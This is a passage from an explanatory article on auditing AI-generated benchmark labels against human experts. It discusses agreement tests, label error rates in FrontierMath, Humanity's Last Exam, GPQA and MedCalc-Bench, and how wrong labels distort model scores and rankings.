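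The test can also give odd results when one label is very common. In one dataset, experts rated summaries from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B scored best on average by the test's measure, although its ratings correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.12). Much of its lead came from ratings of factual consistency, where the experts gave a 5 about 89% of the time and Mistral was the only model to do so about as often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

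*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, largely solves the problem of the fixed margin. It repeatedly draws three human answers for each item and measures how well they agree, then replaces one of the three with the model's answer and measures again. By default, the model passes if the data show that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. If people rarely disagree, this margin is very small. In the example with three unanimous experts, it would be zero and the committee would fail.

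The new test also works when different people label different items, so it suits a benchmark that covers many subjects. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets. Models that reasoned step by step passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations tested, and the share rose to 47.3% with the best prompt for each model. About 100 items were often enough to run the test.

One of their image datasets had independent correct answers, so they could check the test itself. People were right on 94% of its images. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can identify a suitable replacement, though it comes from only one dataset with clear answers.

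The newer test requires at least three human answers per item. Collecting three answers for each of 100 of Pan and Liew's accepted items would take 50 to 100 hours at 10 to 20 minutes per answer. Reviewing all 1,297 items once would take about 216 to 432 hours, so the test would be worthwhile mainly for a benchmark maker planning to use the same committee on many more questions of the same kind.

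## Experts as the yardstick, and what remaining errors do to scores

What an audit shows also depends on how often the experts are right. Suppose an expert agrees with the committee on 97% of items and is right on 95%. The committee could then be right on anywhere from 92% to 98% of items. It is right on 98% if it is right wherever the two differ, and on 92% if it is wrong wherever they differ and all the expert's mistakes are on items where they agree.

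On hard questions, experts can be right much less often than that. For GPQA, a benchmark built in 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and had other specialists in the same field answer them. The second group chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields reached 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average.

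On about a quarter of the questions, two qualified people gave different answers and the second did not concede a clear mistake. A committee that matched a single expert on 74% of all the questions would do about as well as another expert. GPQA Diamond, the subset most often used to test models, can't show how often experts disagree, because its makers chose its questions largely because experts agreed on them.

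### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Over 60 mathematicians helped create it, with funding from OpenAI. The answers are mostly large numbers or symbolic expressions, so a model can't get them right by guessing. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random subsample found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction.

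Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate of faulty problems as 7%. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems at the time and assumed 10% to be cautious. For more than a year, nothing suggested that the error rate was much higher.

In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest problems are in Tier 4. Epoch AI announced this in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* before the human review was complete, and said that most of the flags were probably valid. A month later, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* described the changes in the corrected version.

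| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The "third" is the share of problems that the AI-assisted review flagged as fatally flawed, and some of those flags may have been wrong. The 42% is the share that Epoch AI changed or dropped, and the list of changes doesn't separate fatal errors from lesser ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", so even a minor slip could matter. Neither figure is the share of original answers that were wrong, since some corrections may have changed only a problem's wording.

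The early estimate is unlikely to have been low by chance. The 2024 announcement doesn't give the size of the subsample, but even if it was only 20 problems, with one error, chance would be an unlikely cause. If a third of all problems had been faulty and the reviewers had noticed every fault, they would have found one error or none only about 0.3% of the time. A larger sample would make chance even less likely. Epoch AI added problems after 2024, so the two reviews didn't cover exactly the same set, but the second reviewers probably also missed many errors.

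This isn't surprising, because a typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days. A reviewer with less time has to follow the author's solution, and can miss the same unstated assumption or faulty step the author missed. A strong model can attempt every problem from scratch several times. Even when two experts agree with each other and with a label committee, they may all have accepted the same argument without solving the problem.

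### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit on reviewers' time. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes.

In 2025, FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and Crow, its AI agent for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29%. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that both Crow and the experts had validated.

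The makers responded in a revised version of their paper. Before release, experts had audited a sample of 300 questions, and the makers used the results to remove or revise similar questions. Experts then audited another 300, and each question's author could reply to objections to the answer. Phan and colleagues estimate from this process that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

They also had experts review a health-focused subset and found a disagreement rate of 18%. The rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method. The rule for counting disagreements therefore accounts for several points of the difference from FutureHouse's rate, though perhaps not all of it. An author's reply can correct a reviewer's mistake, but it can also persuade the reviewer to drop a valid objection.

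The overall figures don't necessarily conflict. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the benchmark. If 30% of those answers were wrong and the overall error rate was 15.4%, the error rate in the other subjects would be about 12%. Still, any of these rates is hard to reconcile with the claim in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, that every question has an unambiguous and easily verifiable solution.

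Part of the problem came from how the makers selected questions. They accepted a question for human review only if leading models failed it. But a model that answers correctly also appears to fail if the official answer is wrong, so this filter lets through nearly all questions with wrong official answers. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If 4% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and all of these passed, about 22% of the questions that reached human reviewers would have wrong official answers. The reviewers had five minutes to check each question.

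### Deciding who was wrong

These cases suggest that an auditor should count a disagreement with an expert against the committee only if a second expert, working separately, reaches the same answer as the first, or if a calculation or authoritative source confirms that answer.

A disagreement between the committee and an expert should count against the expert when the expert recognises a mistake, as some of the GPQA specialists did, or when someone can demonstrate the error without relying on the models' agreement. Given the experience with FrontierMath, when a strong model raises a detailed objection, someone who hasn't seen the author's solution should attempt the full problem.

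If competent experts still disagree after reading each other's reasons, or if each of their answers follows from a reasonable reading of the question, the question itself is flawed. An auditor can report the number of these questions separately, so that a committee doesn't get credit for labelling questions that have no single best answer.

The committee and the expert disagreed on one of Pan and Liew's 30 audited items, and the result changes noticeably depending on how that disagreement is classified. If a second expert agreed with the committee, its record would be 30 out of 30. If two options proved defensible, the committee would have made no clear error, but 1 item in 30 would be faulty. The committee and the first expert could also both be wrong on some of the other 29 items, so the auditor should have a second expert answer some of those too.

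### What wrong labels do to a score

Some wrong labels will remain after any affordable review, and they affect tested models differently. If a model's true accuracy is a and a share w of the labels is wrong, its score is

score = a + w × (m − r).

Here m is the share of wrongly labelled items on which the model picks the key's wrong label, and r is the share on which it picks the right answer. The model gains a point for each match with a wrong label and loses one for each right answer that the key contradicts.

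If 30 of 1,000 items (3%) have wrong labels, a perfect model, with r = 1 and m = 0, scores 97%.

| Tested model | True accuracy | Wrong labels it matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 of 30 | 97.0% |
| Wrong only where the committee is wrong, with the same answers | 97% | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| Unrelated to the committee | 90% | 1 of 30 | 87.4% |
| Shares all the committee's mistakes | 90% | 30 of 30 | 93.0% |

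The model that copies the committee's mistakes scores three points higher than the perfect one. The last two models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 5.6 points.

Real models would fall between these extremes. Suppose that on the wrongly labelled items, a model similar to the committee picks the wrong label 50% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, while a less similar model picks the wrong label 10% of the time and the right answer 80%. If both have the same true accuracy, the first scores 2.4 points higher. The scores of the larger models that Pan and Liew tested spanned only about 6 points, so a bias of this size could change their order.

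Other kinds of label error do less harm to rankings. When a person copies the wrong letter into an answer key, models are not especially likely to choose that letter too. Accurate models lose slightly more points than weak ones, which narrows the gaps between them, but their order usually stays the same. Epoch AI found that scores on the corrected FrontierMath rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. However, models are also unlikely to match a wrong FrontierMath answer by accident. Rankings are less likely to stay similar in a multiple-choice benchmark labelled by models, where an error is often an attractive wrong option.

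Errors can also distort conclusions about the limits of AI. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 165 of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch AI estimated that over 30% would remain unsolved even after many more attempts. After subtracting the 10% of problems it assumed were faulty, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. If closer to a third of the problems were fatally flawed, errors could account for most or all of those that seemed out of reach. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. Much of the improvement came from better models, so this score doesn't show how many problems the 2025 models could have solved.

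### MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of a condition, from information about the patient. Its makers used a language model to help produce some of the labels. Researchers who later audited it estimated that at least 27% of the test labels were wrong or impossible to compute from the information given.

They recomputed the labels with a procedure that combined models and physicians, then had physicians check 50 cases. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 74% of these cases (95% confidence interval 60 to 84%), and the original labels matched on 20% (11 to 33%). If 27% of all the original labels were wrong, they should have matched on about 73% of a random sample, so either the 50 cases were unusually doubtful or the 27% is far too low. The 20% match therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the whole benchmark was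 wrong.

The new labels were clearly better on these cases, but about 13 of the 50 still differed from the physicians' answers. Replacing a bad answer key with a model-assisted one can therefore remove many errors but still leave a substantial number.

The original labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. The formula above gives a similar loss for models that are right on 60 to 85% of the items, if 27% of labels are wrong and the models never match the wrong labels. The models seem to have shared few of the label errors, perhaps because they were much stronger than the model that helped make the labels.

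If they had been more like that model, the bias could have gone the other way. A benchmark maker therefore can't correct for label errors by adding a fixed number of points to every score. The errors can also make training less effective. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on the recomputed labels scored 13.5 points higher on physician-labelled cases than one trained on the original labels.

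### How many expert labels a committee can save

A sample of expert labels can correct the bias in each tested model's score. The benchmark's maker first scores the model on every item with the committee's labels. Experts then label a random sample of the items, and the maker adds the resulting change in the model's score on that sample to its full score. If a model scores 87.4% on the whole benchmark, and its score on 200 sampled items rises by 2.5 points under the expert labels, its corrected score is 89.9%.

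This method takes most of its labels from the committee and uses the experts' labels to remove the bias. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

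An example shows where the half comes from. A model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. A judge marks each answer right or wrong and also makes 10 mistakes. The judge is most helpful if all its mistakes are rejections of right answers. It then rejects 10 right answers along with the 10 wrong ones, so the 80 answers it accepts are all right and half of the 20 it rejects are right.

The number of expert labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, a measure of how much the results differ from item to item. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the fifth of answers it rejects are uncertain, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Experts still have to provide 56% as many labels as they would without the judge. For a model with accuracy p, this share is 1/(2p), which approaches one half as p approaches 100%. If the judge's 10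 mistakes were split evenly between right and wrong answers, the share would be about 80%.

A committee's answer key acts as a judge whenever it is used to score a model, so the limit applies to new models that are at least as good as the committee. Pan and Liew used older models on their committee, which makes it more likely that new models will be at least as good. A judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed much more when the model being scored is weaker. In the best case, a judge that is right on 98% of answers could reduce the expert labels needed for a model with 80% accuracy by almost 90%.

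The result applies only partly to checking the labels themselves. Here the answer key takes the place of the tested model, and a second committee can act as the judge. If 97% of the labels are right and the second committee judges fewer than 97% of them correctly, using it can at most halve the number of randomly sampled labels that experts must check to estimate the error rate.

But the proof assumes that experts label a simple random sample, so it doesn't limit an audit that samples each tier separately. If the maker in the example knew that the judge never accepted a wrong answer, experts could sample only the rejected answers and would need a ninth as many labels. In practice they have to check accepted answers too, so the reduction is smaller. With error rates of 1% in Pan and Liew's unanimous tier and 20% in the majority tier, an audit divided optimally between the two would need about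 42% fewer expert labels than a simple random sample.

The limit also concerns only averages. It doesn't restrict how well a committee can find individual errors.

### Applying an audit result elsewhere

An audit result applies only to the set of items sampled and the committee that labelled them. Filtering the items by difficulty afterwards can make the result useless. If the maker of a 1,000-item benchmark with 30 wrong labels keeps only the 200 items that a strong model fails, most of the 30 may remain, and the error rate can rise from 3% to almost 15%. The maker should repeat the audit after filtering.

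Harder items may also be harder to repair. Epoch AI corrected or removed a similar share of problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 and Tiers 1–3, but it removed 14% of those in Tier 4 and less than 2% of those in Tiers 1–3.

The rates for Humanity's Last Exam differ by subject, so subject probably matters too, even within one benchmark. Pan and Liew's textbook questions and market questions therefore each need their own sample.

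A later committee needs a new test even if every member is stronger, because its members may share different mistakes and it will sort the items into different tiers. The maker can reuse the old expert labels for this test if the new models haven't seen them. Stronger models can also uncover errors that an earlier audit missed, so experts should recheck their own labels when the new models' answers contain good reasons to doubt them. Epoch AI has also begun to audit other benchmarks through an initiative called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

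A larger dataset doesn't need a proportionally larger audit if the maker produces the new items in exactly the same way as the old ones, because the precision of the audit's estimate depends mainly on the number of items sampled. But new items often come from new textbooks or templates, which an old audit doesn't cover.

Label bias also matters more as a benchmark grows. With 1,400 items, a model that scores 85% has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so a bias of 2 points is barely distinguishable from chance. With 50,000 items, the margin falls to about 0.3 points, but the bias stays at 2. Two equally accurate models would then appear to differ by far more than chance could explain.
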